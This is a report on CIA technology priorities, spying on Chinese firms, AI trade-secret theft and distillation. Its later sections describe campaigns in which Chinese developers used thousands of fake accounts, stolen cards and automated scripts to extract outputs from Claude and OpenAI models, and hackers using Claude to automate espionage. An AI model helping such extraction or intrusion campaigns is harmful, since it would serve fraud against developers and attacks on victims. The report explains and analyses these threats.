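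The June memorandum requires AI systems to be robust, steerable and controllable, and to preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, which may give more detail on what agencies must test and report. EPIC, a privacy group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

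Human review can also fail when there is too much to review. An analyst who receives 200 AI summaries a day and spends two minutes on each needs six hours and 40 minutes to read them, without checking any of the originals. Speakers at the April summit also raised automation bias, the tendency to trust confident-sounding answers from a machine, which an adversary could exploit by planting false information where the model will find it. Ellis's plan for officers to manage teams of agents would make both problems worse unless the agency limits how much each officer has to approve.

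Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, told the summit that analysts should be free to experiment widely with AI, but that its unrefined output should be kept from policymakers. The CIA could adopt this rule without slowing its trials. It could also disclose whether a policymaker received its first AI-generated report, without revealing the report's contents.

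## Tracking foreign technology as a top priority

Ratcliffe told the AWS Summit that when he became director he had ranked emerging technologies "right up there with China" as the agency's top priority, and that the focus had not changed since. He didn't mention tracking. His phrase could refer to technology that CIA officers use, such as a program that translates documents, technology they spy on, such as a Chinese laboratory's next chip, or both.

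Ratcliffe's speech was almost entirely about technology for the CIA to use. The purchasing rules, the contact office, the data sprint and the CIA's own AI are all meant to give officers better equipment. The Center for Cyber Intelligence is a partial exception, since its hackers can learn what foreign developers are building, but Ratcliffe did not present it that way. He warned that adversaries steal American advances but did not describe any effort to find out what those adversaries have developed themselves.

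### The record since January 2025

Ratcliffe told senators at his confirmation hearing in January 2025 that "as a target, technology is more important than ever," in testimony that The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton replayed a year later. He listed foreign work on AI, quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and space, as well as new methods of surveillance and of catching spies. He said the CIA had acknowledged the problem by creating a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, but that much more had to be done.

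His predecessor, William Burns, had announced that center in October 2021, together with a China Mission Center, so Ratcliffe inherited a unit for each part of his joint priority.

Ratcliffe has usually treated technology as one of the reasons to worry about China, rather than as a separate subject. When he spoke of a technological race at the hearing, he had China in mind. In May 2025, when the CIA released two videos in Mandarin to recruit Chinese officials, he said that the Chinese Communist Party was intent on dominating the world economically, militarily and technologically. If his officers understood the technology priority the same way, they may have given little extra attention to Iranian drones or Russian space weapons.

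Ratcliffe did not say how he made the ranking clear, or to whom. He did not quote a memo to staff or an instruction on the budget, either of which would be direct proof. The formal ranking is classified. It is in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which the director of national intelligence uses to pass the president's priorities to the agencies.

The annual threat hearings in 2025 and 2026 don't show whether tracking foreign technology is a top priority for the CIA. The director of national intelligence presents a joint assessment for all the agencies there, so the order of topics is weak evidence of how the CIA's director divides his own agency's effort. The 2025 assessment began with drug cartels and other criminal groups. It also judged that China aims to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Senators spent much of the 2025 hearing on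 a Signal group chat in which senior officials, including Ratcliffe, had discussed air strikes on Yemen.

Ratcliffe's actions match his words well on the CIA's own use of technology, whatever the results turn out to be. There is less public evidence that they match on tracking foreign technology. He created a mission center for the Americas and counternarcotics and raised the cyber unit to the same rank, but he announced nothing similar for the technology center he had praised at his hearing. The operations in Venezuela and Iran, which he was proudest of in June, also required officers and money that the CIA could otherwise have used for work on China or technology.

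Burns gave better evidence for his own priority when he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2024 that the CIA had more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China in two years. Ratcliffe could give a similar figure for foreign technology without exposing a source, but he did not do so at the summit. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their complaint was mainly about protecting American secrets, but an agency that doesn't know what China lacks will also struggle to predict what China will try to steal.

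### How an agency tracks a technology

If American officials have to decide which AI chips Nvidia, the largest maker of them, may sell in China, they might ask the CIA how far the Chinese alternatives lag.

That question is too vague to send to a spy, so analysts first divide it into smaller ones. How fast is the best Chinese chip? How many can the factories make? Can the manufacturers get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need? Does the software work well enough for engineers to want the chip? How many American chips are Chinese companies getting anyway, legally or through smugglers? The analysts then check what the government already knows and pass the unanswered questions to the people who collect intelligence.

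China's best chip could equal an American one from three years ago, yet China could be much further behind in total computing power because it makes so few chips. The number of working chips depends heavily on the yield, the share that come off the production line without a serious defect. A hypothetical factory that processes 1,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 large chips, starts 720,000 chips a year. It finishes 216,000 working chips if the yield is 30 percent and 432,000 if it is 60 percent. An analyst who knows everything about the factory except its yield could therefore misjudge its output by a factor of two.

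Open sources are the cheapest place to start. Scientific papers show what researchers can do in a laboratory. Patents, job advertisements, government tenders and company accounts give hints about what a firm plans to make and who will buy it. But a company may patent an idea it never uses, and researchers often stop publishing when their work becomes commercially or militarily sensitive, which is when an intelligence agency is most interested in it.

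Sometimes the best way to track foreign technology is to buy a product and take it apart. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights did this with a new Huawei phone and found a Chinese-made processor more advanced than many people in Washington had expected. Anyone with the right laboratory could have done the same, but examining a chip doesn't show how many others the factory had to discard as defective.

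An agency needs secret sources for that. Satellite pictures can show how large a factory is and whether it has new power lines, but not what happens on the production line. Intercepting messages or hacking the company's network might produce the yield figures, and a human source can explain them. An engineer may know that last month's good result came from a small test batch, or that the managers are lying to Beijing about their progress.

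Such a source can take years to recruit. A CIA officer has to find someone with access, meet them secretly, and work out what might persuade them to take an enormous risk. The agency then has to check the information, because the source could be exaggerating or working for Chinese counterintelligence. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. An agency should not ask anyone to take that risk for information available in a company's annual report.

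Finally, analysts combine the evidence. For example, an engineer may report a yield of 60 percent when the factory has bought packaging material for only half the chips that yield would produce. The engineer may be wrong, the factory may have old stock, or the purchase records may be incomplete. If nobody can resolve the conflict, the analysts should give a range, state how confident they are and explain which missing fact matters most. "Between 200,000 and 450,000 chips next year, probably nearer the lower figure" is much more useful to an official writing export rules than "two years behind".

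### What companies know and what they want

American companies have some of the missing facts. Firms that make chip-manufacturing equipment know which machines they sold to China and how often customers order spare parts. Nvidia's engineers can judge a competitor's design, and AI developers can test Chinese models as soon as they appear. Companies may also see a new capability before any government does. Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said on 5 December 2026 that her officers were "with the labs" and that this gave them an unusual view of "both the promise and the peril", according to WGAU's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), an Associated Press report. What companies know may be more useful to analysts than anything they sell, but Ratcliffe did not say whether his Office of Corporate Partnerships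 would gather this knowledge.

Almost everyone who understands the Chinese chip industry has a stake in how advanced it is thought to be. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, which suggested that the controls were working. That same month Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said its chips were a generation behind American ones, a claim that would give Washington little reason to tighten the rules. In September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wants to sell chips there, and it argues that the controls mostly help its Chinese competitors.

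Kessler was counting chips, Ren was comparing individual chips, and Huang was talking about a whole industry's ability to catch up. All three may have been honest, but each chose the measure that suited his position.

AI developers have mixed motives too. A narrow American lead helps them argue for government contracts and quick permits for data centres, while a wide one gives regulators more room to slow AI development. The CIA can reduce the problem by asking companies for facts instead of conclusions. A list of orders Nvidia lost to Huawei would be more useful than Nvidia's opinion of export controls. Analysts should also consult firms with opposing interests, and be more inclined to believe a company when the information it reports is bad for its business.

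### Chinese companies as targets

On 8 September 2026, ten weeks after the summit, Michael Ellis said in a speech at the Billington conference that Chinese companies could be legitimate targets for American intelligence. This was the strongest public sign that the CIA treats technology as a target. The New York Times reported the remarks and called them "rare", according to *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

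Ellis argued that China poses a different kind of threat from the Soviet Union, according to Sofokleousin's *Η CIA αλλάζει στόχο* (2026), a Greek news report. Important knowledge about AI, semiconductors and biotechnology belongs to private companies, or to Chinese organisations very close to them, so an agency that watched only ministries and military bases would miss it. American officials also say that the boundary between state and business is much less clear in China than in the United States.

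Accounts differ on how much Ellis admitted. According to Sofokleousin, he said that companies can be legitimate targets and that the CIA has to widen its mission. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported that he had "implied" that US agencies were spying on Beijing. *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, went furthest and reported him as saying that the United States is already engaged in a broader range of espionage, including against companies. This last version is a confession, so Beijing had an obvious reason to prefer it.

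US intelligence agencies have spied on Chinese companies before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to look for links between the company and the Chinese military. Ellis's openness about such spying was new, and its scale may have been too. By his reasoning, even a biotechnology firm with no known military ties could be a target, because its product might shift the balance of economic power.

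China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 11 September by accusing the United States of "the bandit logic of hegemony" and threatening to use its Counter-Espionage Law, Xinhua reported. CNA wrote that the remarks had raised tensions before a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders. Chinese technology firms will probably watch their staff more closely now, which makes it harder for the CIA to recruit them. American companies could suffer as well. In a public speech, Ratcliffe had named Amazon, Google and Dell as guests of the CIA, and a Chinese customer or official who reads both speeches might reasonably wonder what those firms tell the agency.

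### National security and commercial advantage

The United States has long said that it spies on foreign companies for national security but does not steal their secrets to help its own firms. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, made this distinction in September 2013, after the first Snowden leaks. President Barack Obama wrote the rule into Presidential Policy Directive 28 in January 2014, and Joe Biden repeated it in Executive Order 14086 in 2022.

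The rule lets an agency collect a foreign company's trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage. Looking for sanctions violations, or for signs that a government is directing a company, does not count as seeking such an advantage. The CIA could therefore obtain a Chinese chipmaker's yield figures and use them to advise the president on export controls, but it would break the rule if it gave the chipmaker's manufacturing process to Intel.

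The Chinese ministry cited both documents in its full statement, which Xinhua published as *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), and accused Washington of ignoring its own limits. The public evidence does not support that charge, because Ellis talked about whom the CIA may spy on, not about passing the results to American firms. The ministry would have had a stronger case if it had pointed out that both documents govern only signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and data. They do not cover an engineer who hands papers to a CIA officer. For limits on human spying, the CIA's main work, the public mostly has to rely on the word of officials like Clapper.

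The ministry's better objection is that Washington stretches the idea of national security. If economic competition is a threat, nearly every valuable trade secret becomes a security matter and the rule forbids very little. Ellis's argument leads toward that result. The government could answer the objection by naming the kinds of company or technology that remain off limits, but neither Ellis nor Ratcliffe is reported to have done so.

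American firms can also profit without receiving stolen documents. If intelligence helps the government write an export ban or a tariff that hurts a Chinese company, its American competitors gain. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, defended an older example in The Wall Street Journal in 2000. He wrote that the United States had spied on European companies because they paid bribes to win contracts abroad, and that it gave its evidence to the governments concerned rather than to American firms. An American bidder might still win the contract as a result.

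The CIA's closer ties with industry make the line harder to enforce. An officer who knows from a secret source that a Chinese battery design has failed might steer a purchase, or an In-Q-Tel investment, towards an American company with a different design. The company would benefit from the secret without knowing it. If the CIA wants companies to have a single point of access, it ought to keep the staff who deal with them well apart from those who read such reports. Ratcliffe did not say whether it does.

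The distinction is still worth keeping, because a government that passed stolen designs to one firm would cheat that firm's American competitors and increase the number of people who could expose the source. China also accepted the principle, at least formally, in September 2015, when Xi Jinping and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for the benefit of its companies.

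### The American lead in December 2026

Ratcliffe spoke with Bret Baier of Fox News at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 5 December 2026. He said that the United States was ahead of China in developing the most powerful AI models, but acknowledged that Beijing had narrowed the gap in some areas, according to Enikos, which drew partly on Associated Press reporting. Enikos did not specify the areas or report any estimate of the lead in months. Ratcliffe also said that whoever wins today's technological race will lead the world of tomorrow, nearly the same sentence he had used at his confirmation hearing almost two years earlier.

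The Associated Press described Ratcliffe as "notably reticent and vague" on whether smugglers had taken advanced American chips into China. He said he did not want to give "a classified answer in an unclassified setting", and that the CIA had made sure policymakers knew of its concerns. That is a proper answer from an intelligence chief, but it leaves the public without a fact it needs to judge the lead, because the weakness of China's own factories matters less if Chinese developers have many smuggled chips.

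Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a forum at Harvard on 5 October that the United States was about six months ahead at the frontier, which he called "a material lead", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Bajraktari, who runs SCSP, the group that hosted Ellis in April, also described a tight race. Sullivan's estimate is independent in the sense that he doesn't answer to Ratcliffe or Trump. But he served in the administration that introduced the main controls on AI chips in 2022, and a lasting American lead would reflect well on those controls.

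The two men agree on who is ahead, but what six months means is less clear. It could be the time between the release of an American model and that of a Chinese model that performs as well, but a laboratory may keep its best model private for months. A lead in the quality of the best model is also different from a lead in how many people or agents can use one at once, which depends on chips.

Ratcliffe repeated his comparison with nuclear weapons, which he said had given the United States a strategic advantage that shaped world politics for decades. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. A six-month lead is much shorter, and six months is also the CIA's new target for completing most purchases. If Sullivan is right, when the CIA takes six months to buy an American model, China will have an equal one by the time officers can use it. A Chinese spy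 agency that adopts new models immediately would then have caught up with the CIA.

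## The claim that adversaries steal American AI advances

China could also close the gap by taking American technology instead of matching it. Ratcliffe told the AWS Summit that adversaries across the globe "work to steal and manipulate America's advancements for their own ends". He made this claim about technology in general, without naming a country, company or case, and offered no evidence for it. He added that Trump's team had "repeatedly turned to CIA as one of America's greatest safeguards" against such threats, but gave no example.

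Ratcliffe's speech gave no evidence for the claim, but that doesn't count against it, because an intelligence chief has good reasons not to discuss cases. The public can judge the claim only by what courts, companies and other agencies have disclosed. A court has established one serious theft by an employee. The evidence of large-scale activity mostly concerns chip smuggling and Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American models, neither of which is theft in the ordinary sense.

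### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In 2022 and 2023 he took thousands of pages of confidential material on the company's AI infrastructure. The pages included hardware blueprints and details of the software Google uses to train large models, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Much of the material concerned the tensor processing unit, the AI chip Google designs for its own data centres. He took the documents to build a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He was forming the company, Zhisuan, with a business partner there.

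Federal agents arrested him in March 2024. Prosecutors later charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines both crimes, but economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, while each theft count carries up to 10 years and $250,000, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

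In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation. The Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". Its evidence included his interest in a Chinese "talent plan", a state programme that recruits skilled people.

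In April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought this part of the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On 29 June 2026, the day before Ratcliffe's speech, he refused to overturn the theft convictions but put off a decision on espionage. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported.

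On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give its officials any secrets. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

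Ding's case proves that one employee could steal some of Google's most valuable AI secrets, but it doesn't prove Ratcliffe's claim if his "adversaries" are governments. China's AI industry could have gained from what Ding took whether or not an official asked for it, but prosecutors had to show what he intended. Proving intent usually requires messages, payments or a documented relationship, and much of this evidence would be in China, where American investigators can't collect it.

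The Justice Department has had the same trouble with a company the Chinese state owns outright. In July, it dropped its economic espionage charges against Pangang Group and three subsidiaries after 15 years and agreed never to bring them again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

A rival doesn't always need documents to obtain a company's research. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a valuable research insight may fit in a sentence, and that researchers carry such insights in their heads when they change employers. A company can forbid departing staff to pass on its secrets, but it can't easily tell whether an idea a former employee uses in a new job came from the old one.

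### Breaking in to steal a model

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Zhisuan would still have had to build what Ding's blueprints described, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model almost at once. The thief avoids the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs, and can modify the model, for example to remove its safeguards. Toner estimated that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to copy unnoticed.

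Toner's list of known thefts from the industry contains no case of stolen weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach a year later, reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American AI developers. Much of the data could probably help a competitor train a model, but Toner did not link the breach to any government.

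A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Toner cited a 2024 study by RAND, a research institute, which found many weaknesses that frontier developers could fix immediately and others that would take years of investment. The absence of a known theft is therefore only mildly reassuring. There is some indirect evidence against one, since a Chinese company that had the weights of the latest Claude would have little reason to open thousands of fake accounts to question it, as Anthropic accuses several of doing. A spy agency could still have the weights and not be sharing them.

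Ratcliffe also accused adversaries of "manipulating" American advances, but did not explain what he meant. The best public example is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes hackers who used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic linked them to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds operation. The hackers stole e-mails from at least two makers of drone components and a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They did not need the newest models, since Anthropic found no use of Claude Fable or Mythos in any of the cyber operations it reported.

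### Smuggled chips and stolen designs

Chip smuggling and technology theft harm the United States in different ways, though officials often speak of them together. Smugglers usually buy their chips, so the manufacturer is paid and keeps its secrets. Their crime is sending the chips to a country or customer that US export controls exclude. Someone who steals a chip's design takes a secret, but gets no computing power from it until a factory makes the chip. Toner noted that designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

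A Chinese developer who wants to train a model this year would therefore gain much more from a crate of smuggled Nvidia chips than from Google's blueprints, though a Chinese chip designer planning for the next decade might prefer the blueprints.

Recent enforcement has focused on hardware. The Next Web reported that American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and that Taiwanese prosecutors had detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet, which leaves no shipment for customs officers to find.

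The affair around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also involves suspicions about chips. He had a relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese woman who helped run Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November intelligence officials told congressional aides that they still did not fully understand her role, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026). On 5 December Ratcliffe said he had briefed the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence, on the relationship (Davis, *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal is too big*, 2026). He also said that people with security clearances would have to disclose such a tie (Sinkewicz, *CIA director pressed on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance,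 China concerns*, 2026). Jensen Huang has denied giving her sensitive information about Nvidia or its chips, and says the company complied with export controls. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. The briefing suggests that the agencies took the matter seriously, but no public evidence shows that secrets or chips reached China through the relationship.

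### How distillation works

Most of the accusations in 2026 concerned distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones.

Suppose a developer's model is bad at calculating times. The developer asks it when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, and the model gives 15:35. The developer then puts the same question to a stronger model, which writes that 95 minutes is one hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that another 35 minutes makes it 16:15. The developer collects 50,000 worked answers like this, about trains, work shifts and recipes, and trains the weaker model on them.

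A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word. After the words "95 minutes is one", the student might give "hour" a probability of only 0.2. The next word in the teacher's answer is "hour", so the training program calculates an error of about 1.6, the negative natural logarithm of 0.2. It then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the error. If the probability rises to 0.8, the error falls to about 0.2. The program repeats this for every word of the 50,000 answers. By the end, the student has learned to convert minutes into hours before adding them. It can then work out that a 130-minute bus ride starting at 9:50 ends at noon, even if that question was not among the 50,000.

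The student never receives the teacher's weights and ends up with different ones. It can still acquire the skill, because the worked answers show the method. But it learns only what the questions bring out, so 50,000 answers about time will not teach it contract law. It also has to be fairly capable already to use the answers. Distillation can shorten or replace some stages of a model's development, as Toner explained, but it can't copy the whole model.

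Google researchers introduced the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The student originally learned from all the probabilities the teacher assigned, and "90 percent dog, 9 percent wolf, 1 percent car" gives it more information about a picture than "dog" alone. Customers of a commercial AI model usually see only the finished text, but they can make up for this by collecting many answers or by getting the model to write out its reasoning. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had made Claude write out its reasoning. It said DeepSeek had also made Claude grade answers against set criteria, and that the grades were for training DeepSeek's own model.

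### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions. It said the employees had also written code to collect its models' outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, which quoted the memo. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called this the Chinese Communist Party's playbook of "steal, copy, and kill", according to NDTV.

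Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told two senators in a letter that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

| Company accused by Anthropic | Accusation | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
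|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | About 25,000 | 28.8 million |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, while DeepSeek, which attracts most of the political attention, accounted for less than 1 percent. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which an honest customer who used the model heavily might also reach. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. It found repetitive questions, shared payment methods, and technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's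 traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check this evidence, but the amount of detail makes a simple mistake unlikely.

Google also reported distillation attacks on its models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee in April that Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had all accused Chinese companies of such attacks.

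The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, who runs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were distilling American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", PBS (2026) reported. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts but did not say how many exchanges were involved, and Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies. According to Asia Times, he conceded that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals.

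Anthropic's September threat report accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). This figure may include some of the 28.8 million from June. Anthropic also said the campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys.

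On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the Department of Homeland Security agency that helps protect civilian networks, issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weak charge, because the campaigns had already been in the news by then. The agencies did not say that Beijing had ordered or paid for the campaigns.

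Some details of the advisory are odd. The three agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates, or mixed up the dates. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, though OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download. The main accusation could still be right, but the agencies should have checked the list more carefully.

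On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of "wide-scale distillation", as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly. China's government has been more forceful. In September it warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tries to hold back Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as cover for a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese progress, especially China's open-source models.

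### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

Leading American developers prohibit customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the Chinese companies had broken their terms of service, which Toner described as a contractual violation. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the fake accounts also got around that restriction. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks the contract, or sue, but a San Francisco company is unlikely to achieve much by suing a firm in Hangzhou.

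There is a reasonable case for calling it theft. American developers spend their money on improving the quality of their models' answers, and a competitor who collects millions of those answers under false names gets some of the benefit without most of the cost. Toner thinks a company that recreates a rival's training data this way could be acquiring trade secrets by improper means, though courts have not settled the question. Using stolen credit cards is a crime whatever the cards pay for. Members of Congress already call the practice theft, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April.

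The argument against calling this theft is that the developers were selling these answers. They still have their models, and in many cases somebody paid for the access. US copyright law protects only what humans create, so a developer can hardly claim copyright in text that its model wrote. Academics often distil commercial models, and companies mostly tolerate it as long as nobody builds a competitor. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's February accusation as part of a wider dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

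American developers also trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. These practices don't excuse fake accounts, but they make it awkward for the industry to argue that training a model on someone else's text is stealing.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, most of the conduct is best described as breach of contract by deception, and the conduct involving stolen cards or keys as fraud. Ratcliffe's word "steal" is imprecise, although the conduct could do as much commercial damage as theft.

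### How much it explains

American officials and experts disagree more about how important distillation is. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI development. In February, Anthropic said a little more cautiously that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up, and told senators that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative".

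Nobody has published the evidence that would settle this. The three agencies based their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale shows only that the Chinese companies considered distillation worthwhile, and they might have reached similar results more slowly without it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions against the companies, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one of them. The September disclosures did not measure its role in China's wider AI sector either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

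By the published count, MiniMax had 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each yielded 1,000 words, the company collected roughly 13 billion words. Frontier models train on trillions of words, and 13 billion is about a quarter of one percent of a five-trillion-word training set. MiniMax therefore could not have obtained most of its model's general knowledge from Claude.

The last stages of training need far less data, however, and do much to determine how well a model reasons, writes code or works as an agent. DeepSeek reported in its January 2025 paper on R1 that it had used about 800,000 examples to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Sixteen million exchanges are plenty by that standard, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 could have been useful. Distillation probably helps Chinese developers a good deal with the skills that American companies have recently added to their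 models, and much less with what models learn in the earlier stages of training.

Several of the people making these estimates benefit from high ones. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and argues that Chinese successes don't show the controls are failing because distillation explains them. US officials would rather attribute a narrowing lead to cheating than to good Chinese engineering, while Chinese companies that want to look innovative have reason to prefer low estimates. Toner, who does not work for a developer, has less at stake, though she also favours stronger protection for American AI companies.

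If the three agencies are right, closing the fake accounts would soon restore much of the American lead. If Toner is right, closing them would slow the Chinese companies somewhat, and a government that concentrated on distillation might neglect more harmful thefts, especially of model weights.

### Who protects the companies

AI developers do most of the work of defending against distillation, because only they can see who is using their models. The September advisory urges them to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn. Altering answers is risky because a company that mistakes an honest customer for a distiller will be selling that customer a worse product without saying so. Just Security, citing Bloomberg, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share only limited information on distillation because they are unsure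 what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other.

The FBI investigates trade secret theft and foreign spying in the United States, and Justice Department prosecutors take the cases to court, as they did with Ding. The Commerce Department runs the export controls and keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The House bill would require the department to decide whether to add companies that distil American models. A listing could hurt Alibaba more than closing accounts would, because the company also needs chips and software. But American cloud companies would then have to screen their customers more carefully.

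The NSA is responsible for helping companies defend themselves. In a June memorandum, which the White House published, Trump told the NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence to form partnerships with willing AI companies by 3 October. Officials may then share warnings about attackers, test a company's defences, help vet its staff and improve the security of its data centres. The memorandum does not name the CIA among the agencies responsible. The CIA also did not sign the September advisory, which makes it harder to see what Ratcliffe meant when he called the agency one of the country's greatest safeguards against this threat.

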